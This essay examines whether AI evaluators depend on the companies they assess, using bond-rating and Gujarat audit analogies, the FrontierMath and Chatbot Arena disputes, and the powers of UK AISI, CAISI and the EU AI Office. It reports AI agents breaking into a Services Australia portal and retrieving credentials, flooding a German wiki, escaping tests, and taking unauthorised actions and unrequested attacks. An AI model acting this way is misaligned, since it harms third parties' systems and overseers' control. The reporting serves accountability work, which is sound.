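Bond ratings allow a comparison of an assessor's judgments before and after the companies it assesses start paying it. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and a high rating usually lowers the interest the borrower pays. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had switched four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the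 same bonds between 1971 and 1978.

While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer some $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This is hard to explain without a conflict of interest.

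But some of the higher ratings may have reflected better information rather than leniency. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that issuers who pay an agency also tell it more. After agencies switched to charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that charged investors.

The same ambiguity arises in AI. An embedded evaluator who gives a company a better report than outsiders do may be lenient, or she may have seen good safeguards that they couldn't see. With bonds, researchers could count the defaults to find out whose ratings had been more accurate. They have no such count for a judgement that the risk of an AI catastrophe is low, and waiting for catastrophes to test that judgement would be dangerous.

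Other funders have interests too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investors' own positions can bias the ratings they pay for, though the bias is smaller when the rated company's investors are sophisticated. By analogy, an assessor whose donors fear an AI catastrophe may find alarming results easier to publish than reassuring ones. A company-funded assessor would probably have the opposite problem, so having both kinds has some merit.

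### What carries over to AI

The same incentive applies to AI assessors, because a company can decline to invite them back, just as a plant in Gujarat could replace an auditor who reported too much. False readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit, so a sceptical reader might look for bias by checking whether AI evaluation results often fall just short of a danger threshold. This check only works if the threshold is a number, and for biological weapons, as thezvi complained, it can be hard to say what number would count.

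The recheck is much harder to copy in AI auditing. An engineer in Gujarat could go back to the same chimney with the same equipment. Collecting and analysing the samples for an audit cost around 20,000 rupees, or about $400 at the time. Someone can also repeat a test on a released AI model, though this may cost thousands of dollars and the company may have changed the model since. But a second team usually can't get the evidence behind a judgement that a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent inside its own systems. Even the first team's colleagues may not see all of that evidence, since METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive information in silos within the organisation.

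Gujarat also had a regulator that could act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the plants, so more truthful reports gave the dirtiest plants a good reason to clean up. An honest report on an AI model might change the company's behaviour less if no regulator could act on it.

J-PAL thinks it reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the reforms would produce similar results in other audit markets, but Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. J-PAL's optimism seems fair for tests on released models with clear pass marks, but it is premature for judgements about secret models until someone finds a substitute for the recheck.

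### The evidence from AI itself

No published study seems to have compared dependent and independent assessors of frontier AI on the same evidence, let alone assigned assessors to the two groups at random. So nobody knows whether dependence on a company biases what assessors report, or by how much.

The small number of audits makes such a study difficult. METR's list contains fifteen model evaluations. Suppose dependence mattered as much as it did in Gujarat, so that dependent assessors wrongly cleared a model 29% of the time and independent ones 5%. A researcher would need about 40 audits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If independent assessors made the mistake 17% of the time, she would need about 190 of each. She would also have to know whether each model should have been cleared.

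Instead, the field has a few documented disputes. One concerns FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public only on the day of that announcement. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch AI's paper had not acknowledged OpenAI's support. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped create the problems hadn't known about it either.

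Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out its terms with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except that it would not receive the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI was free to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before announcing the benchmark, but got permission only ahead of o3's announcement.

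The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI concedes that it should have done so more systematically. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that the company had reported the result accurately. But according to The Decoder, he also wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the 50 held-back problems. The arrangement may not have affected the score, but it did affect what the public knew about the benchmark when the score attracted the most attention.

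The 50 problems were the closest equivalent in this case to Gujarat's repeat readings, but they were an imprecise check. A model with a true success rate of 25% would typically score between 13% and 37% on so few problems. Such a test could expose a model that had memorised most of its answers, but it would easily miss a slightly inflated score.

Epoch AI has since committed to disclosing sponsorship and data agreements with industry. It still works for AI companies, and its funding page for 2025 and 2026 lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among its clients. But it relies mainly on donors, and received $22.7 million from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so it could probably afford to lose any one of these clients. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. Because these investments are diversified, they give it little reason to favour one company, but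 they do give it some stake in the industry doing well.

The other dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that shows users answers from two anonymous models and tallies which they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could withhold disappointing scores.

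Such a policy can inflate a score without anyone casting a false vote. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain may be genuine, and new votes after release would gradually correct the part due to chance. But readers can't adjust for this unless the operator tells them how many variants the company tried. An operator that wants companies to keep submitting models has some reason to offer them private tests.

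### How assessors defend their arrangements

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. It aims to avoid conflicts of interest and to disclose any it can't avoid in the relevant reports. Its ban on donations from frontier companies' employees replaced a looser rule. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding.

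In the same post, Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She has dealt with one of her own by selling her shares in OpenAI, her former employer. When she left the company, she also signed an agreement not to disparage it, though she understands from later legal advice that the agreement is unlikely to be enforceable.

These measures address donations and shares but not METR's need for access. Its free tokens are also valuable. The $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation would have been a large fee for six days on site. Refusing cash is still worthwhile, because METR could keep paying its staff during a dispute with a company, even if some of their work had to stop.

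Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that a healthy evaluation industry should pay evaluators fairly, and it generally asks the companies it evaluates for a market price. It describes this as a temporary arrangement until other ways of funding the work become practical. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the result, and turns down separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

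One advantage of an agreed fee over free tokens is that everyone involved knows its value. Apollo's rules also prevent clients from paying for a good result, the crudest form of bias, but they can't remove an assessor's hope of another contract. In Gujarat, the old system gave auditors a reason to build what Duflo and colleagues call "a reputation for leniency", since such a reputation made plants more likely to hire them.

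Assessors can reply that leniency would ruin them, because approval from an assessor nobody trusts is worth little to a company. *The Market for Liars* models a version of this argument mathematically. In the model, some auditors start with a reputation for honesty, and under certain conditions they refuse bribes for fear of losing it. They also charge higher fees. The other auditors take bribes, because even refusing every time wouldn't earn them a good reputation. If AI auditing works like this, reputation may keep METR honest but have little effect on a new, little-known assessor.

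The evidence from practice is mixed. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) summarises critics' argument that the fear of losing their reputation doesn't deter rating agencies enough. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that some auditors in Gujarat did good work although the general standard was low. They suggest that these auditors stayed in business by using their good name to protect selected clients from the regulator's attention. Plants with better auditors incurred fewer costly penalties, but this may be because cleaner plants hired better auditors.

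Dependent assessors have also published results that companies can't have welcomed, such as METR's findings on Anthropic's warning threshold and SecureBio's account of its shortened test of Astra. METR also reported vulnerabilities at Anthropic in a March 2026 review and published recommendations on how OpenAI should test its open-weight models. These reports are good evidence that companies don't simply dictate what assessors report.

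They are weaker evidence that there is no bias. Gujarat's auditors also reported bad news under the old rules, with about 17% of their readings over the legal limit. When the colleges checked a sample of the same kind of plants, 44% of readings were over the limit.

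## Which outcomes do AI companies have reason not to examine?

In Gujarat, plants had to let an auditor measure their pollution, whether or not they wanted to know the result. AI companies mostly decide for themselves which effects of their models to study, and they have good reasons to avoid studying some.

### Ordinary reasons to leave a question alone

Suppose a researcher at an AI company proposes a study of whether heavy use of its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. A lawyer may object, even without believing that the chatbot harms anyone, because a finding of harm would leave the company with a document showing that it knew. People who later sue over that harm could obtain the document and argue that the company should have acted.

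Other questions get little attention because the people affected aren't customers. A translator who loses clients to a chatbot may never open an account, so she may not appear in the company's usage figures or complain to its support staff.

Some effects take years to show. To find out whether children who use chatbots for homework write worse at 18, a company would have to follow them for longer than it sells any one model, so the findings would be about a product that no longer existed.

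No team is responsible for some questions, including ones about a product's wider effects. The people who run a coding tool are responsible for its users and revenue. The number of junior programmers hired depends on all such tools, including competitors', so no product team has much reason to spend its budget studying it.

When a company has published nothing on a question, outsiders can't easily tell whether it never studied the question or studied it and kept the results. If it has published something, it may have left out the findings it disliked. Brundage and colleagues make a similar complaint about safety tests, where public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. Any remedy has to distinguish missing studies from withheld results, because a duty to publish achieves nothing if there is no study.

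### What developers leave out of their reports

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) looked for topics that developers neglect. It covered 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. It scored each document on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A topic scored 0 if the document left it out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret.

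Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each topic, so nearly all of them covered it, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it omitted.

Comparisons among the developers' own reports are more informative. Only 15 of the 186 reports (8%) mentioned data and moderation labour. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Meta averaged 2.75 and Anthropic 0, so at least some companies can measure and report these costs. Reporting on bias has declined less steadily. Its average score fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 in the next.

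Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another interviewee said that companies report nothing about their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Several also said that they knew of no good test for most of these topics, and that designing one takes a lot of time.

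The scores measure what developers reported, so a company with a low score may have done studies it did not report. Reuel and colleagues also excluded effects on people and society, such as inequality and loss of trust, because these depend on how people use a model. Their survey therefore has no figures on lonely users or translators.

### The study that Meta stopped

One dispute over unpublished research concerns social media. The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) describes court filings in which plaintiffs accuse Meta of calling off research into what happens when people stop using its products. People who stopped using Facebook for a week had reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Fast Company. The plaintiffs say Meta never published this result, blamed it internally on the "existing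 media narrative" about the company, and told Congress it couldn't quantify harm to teenage girls.

Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reprints messages from Meta staff quoted in the filings. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that staying silent would resemble what the tobacco industry did about cigarettes.

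Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a fuller version of his reply, published by LegalReader, he called the study a pilot to test whether the design could overcome expectation effects. People who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. He said the pilot failed to solve this problem, so the work ended.

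Expectation effects are a real difficulty because people who quit Facebook know they have quit. But a failed pilot is usually a reason to try a better design, and the plaintiffs say Meta did no further work. The filings contain messages chosen by one side, so they don't settle whether the study was sound.

The case may also discourage other companies from doing such research, because Meta's researchers produced some of the evidence that plaintiffs are now using against it. A company that never ran a study has no such evidence to hand over. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers who report problems in good faith. That would weaken the incentive to avoid research, but protection that is too broad could also shield a company that knew about a harm and did nothing.

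### OpenAI's economists

Four unnamed people told Wired that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing studies of AI's economic downsides, according to a summary of the report in Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. At least two members of its economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who resigned in September 2025. His parting message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm, according to an extract from the Wired report in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. He declined to comment to Wired and has since joined METR.

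According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light*, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, answers to its head of global affairs. His team's published findings include an estimate that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The reporting line gives the team's managers a reason to prefer good news, but doesn't show that they suppressed any bad news.

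OpenAI says its economists still publish rigorous analysis. In a memo after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that the company should build solutions as well as point out problems.

Four anonymous sources and a resignation are enough reason to take the complaint seriously. To test it, an outsider would need a list of every study the team started, to compare with the ones it published. Medical researchers address the same problem by publicly registering trials before they begin. An AI company could register its economic research the same way without revealing anything about how it builds models.

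### Eighty-three days between breach and notice

A company can also publish a finding too late for the people affected to act on it. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal model without the usual safeguards about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands on the server and retrieved internal files, but did not access individual patients' records.

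Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later. The company sent an email to a public address for reporting security flaws on 10 September, at least 29 days after its team recorded the breach. The government was also slow. Services Australia took a day and a half to notice the email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

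At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Services Australia might not have discovered the breach of its system without OpenAI's email.

Even after the wait, OpenAI's account was incomplete. Its September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys), but its statement later that month, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. In the statement, OpenAI also apologised for its handling of the incident. The company has since begun notifying affected organisations immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and Kwon told the hearing that it would support a legal duty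 to report breaches.

California already requires developers to report some incidents, but Goyal and colleagues note that the duty applies only to "critical safety incidents", a narrow category that mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. Even the attack on Hugging Face didn't qualify. The Medicare breach presumably didn't either, because it happened during training and evaluation and injured nobody.

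OpenAI also kept quiet for several weeks about an incident in which its agents posted messages on a German wiki for software developers, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years before roughly 17,000 posts appeared on it. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and made the incident public in a report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company said that its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

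The two cases differed in who held the records. Anyone could read the wiki's edit history, but the best evidence of what the model had done in the Medicare portal was on OpenAI's computers.

### What companies have looked for

AI companies sometimes look for problems that could embarrass them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its own records, and has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It began this review only after the Hugging Face attack, but around the time of the hearing it was spending over $500,000 a day on it. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins and published what it found.

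Computer break-ins are much easier to look for than most social harms. They leave traces in the AI company's own logs, and the victim is usually an organisation that the company can identify and contact. Users' conversations may contain hints that someone is becoming more isolated, but they won't show that a translator has lost income.

Some company-backed research does examine effects on users that develop slowly. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial in which about 1,000 people used ChatGPT. Participants who used it more each day tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence. OpenAI published this result even though it was unflattering. However, everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have been less lonely without the chatbot.

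On jobs, OpenAI's economists have studied how people use ChatGPT, in research that Cunningham co-authored before he left. In April 2026 OpenAI also hosted a discussion of usage data and the labour market with academics from Wharton and UCLA. Although a panel discussion is not a study, inviting outside economists makes it somewhat harder for the company to present only one side.

### How an outsider would find out

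Suppose an investigator suspects that a chatbot lowers its users' wellbeing. She could recruit volunteers, ask a random half to stop using it for a month, and then give everyone the same questionnaire. The number of people she needs in each half, or arm, is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary between people. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (its power). For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, she needs about 1,570 people per arm.

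An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is hard to notice in any one person. But if wellbeing follows a bell curve and the chatbot lowers everyone's score by that much, the share of people below the old cutoff for the worst-off 5% would rise to about 6.1%. Among 100 million users, that would be 1.1 million more people.

A real trial needs extra volunteers. If a fifth of them drop out, the trial has to start with about 1,960 per arm. If only half of the people assigned to stop using the chatbot do so, the measurable effect halves and the required number quadruples to about 6,280 per arm. A university could still afford a trial like this. At an assumed $100 per person, the basic version with 3,140 people costs $314,000. The OpenAI and MIT trial compared three ways of using ChatGPT with about 330 people each, which is only enough to detect differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more.

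Her trial would have the same weakness Stone saw in Meta's, because the volunteers would know they had given up the chatbot. A company can avoid this by making its chatbot slightly less flattering for a random half of consenting users, without telling them which half. An outsider could run a similar experiment by building her own chat app on a company's model, but volunteers might not confide in her app as they do in their own chatbot accounts.

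Rare harms need far more people. For a harm that affects a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other, the formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If a chatbot doubled the rate of some psychiatric emergency from 1 to 2 per 10,000 users, a researcher would need about 235,000 people per group to detect the increase. She would expect about 24 cases in the group without the chatbot and 47 in the group using it.

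| What the investigator wants to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| A wellbeing effect of 0.2 standard deviations | 390 |
| A wellbeing effect of 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 |
| A wellbeing effect of 0.05 standard deviations | 6,280 |
| A harm rising from 1 to 2 per 1,000 | 23,500 |
| A harm rising from 1 to 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 |
| A harm rising from 1 to 1.1 per 10,000 | 16.5 million |

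At $100 each, 470,000 volunteers would cost $47 million. In practice, she would have to use existing records, such as the company's usage logs or hospital files.

She would need fewer people for a case-control study, in which she would find patients who had suffered such an emergency and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who hadn't. If 20% of the comparison group were heavy users, and heavy use doubled the odds of an emergency, about 170 people in each group would be enough. But at these rates, she would have to search the hospital records of about 1.4 million people to find 170 patients. She would also need to know how much each person had used the chatbot, and people's memories of that are unreliable.

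People who are already unwell may turn to a chatbot more often, so even a very precise comparison of large numbers of heavy and light users could lead an investigator to blame the chatbot for an illness that came first. A better comparison uses changes that the users didn't choose. When a company gives a new model to some users a few weeks before others, an investigator can check whether the harm rises first among those who got it first. Only the company knows exactly who received which model and when.

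For many questions about what happens to people, company data is harder to get than computing power. The computing power for such work is often cheap. Having an inexpensive model read 100,000 tokens of conversation from each of 470,000 users would cost about $4,700 at $0.10 per million tokens. OpenAI's search for misbehaving agents is an exception, covering some 50 petabytes of records and occupying about 7,000 chips. But even an outsider with that many chips couldn't do the search without the records.

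### Partial ways to get the data

Users can supply some of the data themselves by downloading their chat histories and giving them to researchers, a method called data donation. EU data protection law entitles users to a copy of their personal data, so researchers don't need an agreement with the company. Researchers can read whole conversations and ask the donors about their lives. An investigator could also ask the 170 patients and the comparison group for their chat histories, which would be more reliable than their memories.

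Donors are unlikely to be typical users, though. People who have had a breakdown may not want to share the conversations that preceded it, and people who have died can't donate theirs. If people who suffered the harm were half as likely to donate as everyone else, a true rate of 2 per 10,000 would look like 1 per 10,000, which would hide the entire increase. Donors may also delete embarrassing conversations before sharing their files, and the files may not show which experiments the company was running on them.

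Linked records are better for studying slow effects. Researchers match information about people's chatbot use with health, tax or school records, preferably inside a statistical office that removes the names before anyone analyses the data. They can then follow the same people for years without contacting them again, and include people who never used a chatbot, such as the translator. This works best in countries where most public records use the same personal identification number.

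Public records don't show who uses a chatbot, so researchers have to ask people or obtain the logs. People's answers can put them in the wrong group, which makes effects harder to detect. If a fifth of the people in each of two equal groups are misclassified, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations shrinks to 0.06, and researchers need about 4,400 people per group instead of 1,570. Usage logs would remove most of that error, but the company would have to agree to match them to the study's participants, and in many countries the users would have to agree too.

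The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a stronger claim to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she works for a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding and can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request for the data. The company can ask for changes to the request only if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

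Under these rules, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the law's list of these includes serious harm to mental wellbeing but not the loss of jobs. A chatbot is covered only if the European Commission classes it as a very large platform or search engine. Researchers can ask only for data that the company already has, so the regulator can't request records of which users saw which version of a chatbot if the company never kept them, or results from an experiment it never ran.

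## What can today's public evaluation institutions do without the companies' consent?

Regulators who enforce the Digital Services Act can make a large platform hand over data it already has. Of the three main public evaluation institutions, only the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has comparable power over the companies that build frontier models. The Office has been able to demand information and test models under the EU's AI Act since August 2026. UK AISI and CAISI, its US counterpart, can test released models as customers and run tests of open-weight models on their own machines. They need the company's agreement for anything else.

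| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Not given; the budget suggests about 30 people in all | Not given; also uses outside experts |
| Compute | Priority use of public supercomputers | Not given; the budget suggests about $1 million a year | Not given |
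| Legal power over companies | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, order corrections, restrict sales and impose fines |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement | Disputed |
| Remit | Misuse, loss of control, influence on people, resilience | National security and foreign models | Large-scale harm, manipulation, fundamental rights |
| Publication | Publishes critical results | Has stopped publishing its evaluations | Has announced requests but no findings |

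### What Britain gets by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has agreements with companies that give it access ordinary customers don't get. It tests leading models before release and says it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. One of its teams attacks the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, to see whether a misbehaving model could get past them. AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It has also announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but no law obliges any of these companies to keep cooperating.

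The public supercomputers don't remove this dependence, because AISI would need a copy of a closed model's weights to run it on them. AISI lists the supercomputers and its early access to models among its resources, but doesn't claim that any company lets it run a closed model there. Without the weights, it has to send its prompts to the company's servers and can use the public machines only for supporting work, such as simulating the network that a model attacks or analysing the transcripts.

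AISI can run open-weight models, unlike closed ones, wherever it likes. In 2026 it found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Such studies show a government what anyone with enough hardware can now do, but they come too late to inform a decision about releasing the newest closed models.

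In August and September 2026, AISI published two reports that companies can't have welcomed. The first covered its own hacking tests in late July, in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI tested with its cybersecurity filters off, took two. In the second, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

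AISI has some freedom to publish, since both reports named the models. The September report is better evidence, because the August one was partly about a failure of AISI's own security, and OpenAI had already disclosed the attack on Hugging Face by then. Neither report reveals what the agreements allow a company to remove, or whether AISI has kept other findings private. But AISI published the August report only a week after the tests, while OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. AISI's own records of what the agents did helped, because it didn't have to wait for a company to find them.

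### America's small institute

By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* describes a tiny organisation without a permanent leader. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

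Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank known as IFP, counts about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its assigned work and up to $84 million for all of it:

| Work | Yearly cost |
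|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contractors and compute | About $32 million |

IFP assumes an average salary of $195,200, or about $350,000 per person with benefits and other costs. It adds 10% for further overheads, then adds 10% of the resulting sum for contractors and 8% of the same sum for compute. On these assumptions, the full version would employ about 185 people and spend $5.7 million a year on compute. A budget of $15 million would pay for about 33 people and $1 million of compute.

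The assumptions about pay and compute both look low. METR's research posts start at more than $285,000, though IFP accepts that CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than the normal government limit. A thorough search for rare behaviour across 200 tasks would cost $12 million, more than twice what the full version could spend on compute in a year without free credits from companies.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs because testing a model costs about the same in either country, so the estimates based on tasks are more useful.

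The president requested $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's minimal version. IFP wants public money to pay for the core work, but it also supports a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could fund some of CAISI's activities. But company donations to a body that tests companies' models would raise the same concerns about bias as the fees companies pay to private assessors.

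CAISI's legal position is also weak. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, the executive can rename the centre or change its purpose. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to The Information, as cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

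Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders are unlikely to notice such a change when a body doesn't publish its evaluations.

CAISI needs agreements with companies to test their closed models. Under such agreements, it joined UK AISI in testing OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024. Partners have published some of its more recent work. In July 2026, AISI published its joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test that the data company Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October.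 The test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models and found that they answered most questions even when they identified the potential for misuse.

### Europe's untested powers

The AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and fine companies, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

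An investigation usually begins with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Unlike Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Article 92 doesn't require the company to approve the assessor or the questions.

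The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq gives 29 August. In one set, it asked about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent another to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

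The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor, the concern that Korbak says he raised inside OpenAI.

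In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. So four months after its powers took effect, the AI Office had asked the two companies questions but had not publicly taken any stronger step.

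Its powers over unreleased models are also uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could also count as failures of risk assessment, even though the Act exempts research.

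According to the official, the AI Office couldn't step in while a dangerous model was still contained in a company's test environment. This is hard to reconcile with Stan's account that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the official is right, the AI Office can't legally demand access to models at that stage, though UK AISI can examine them when companies invite it to.

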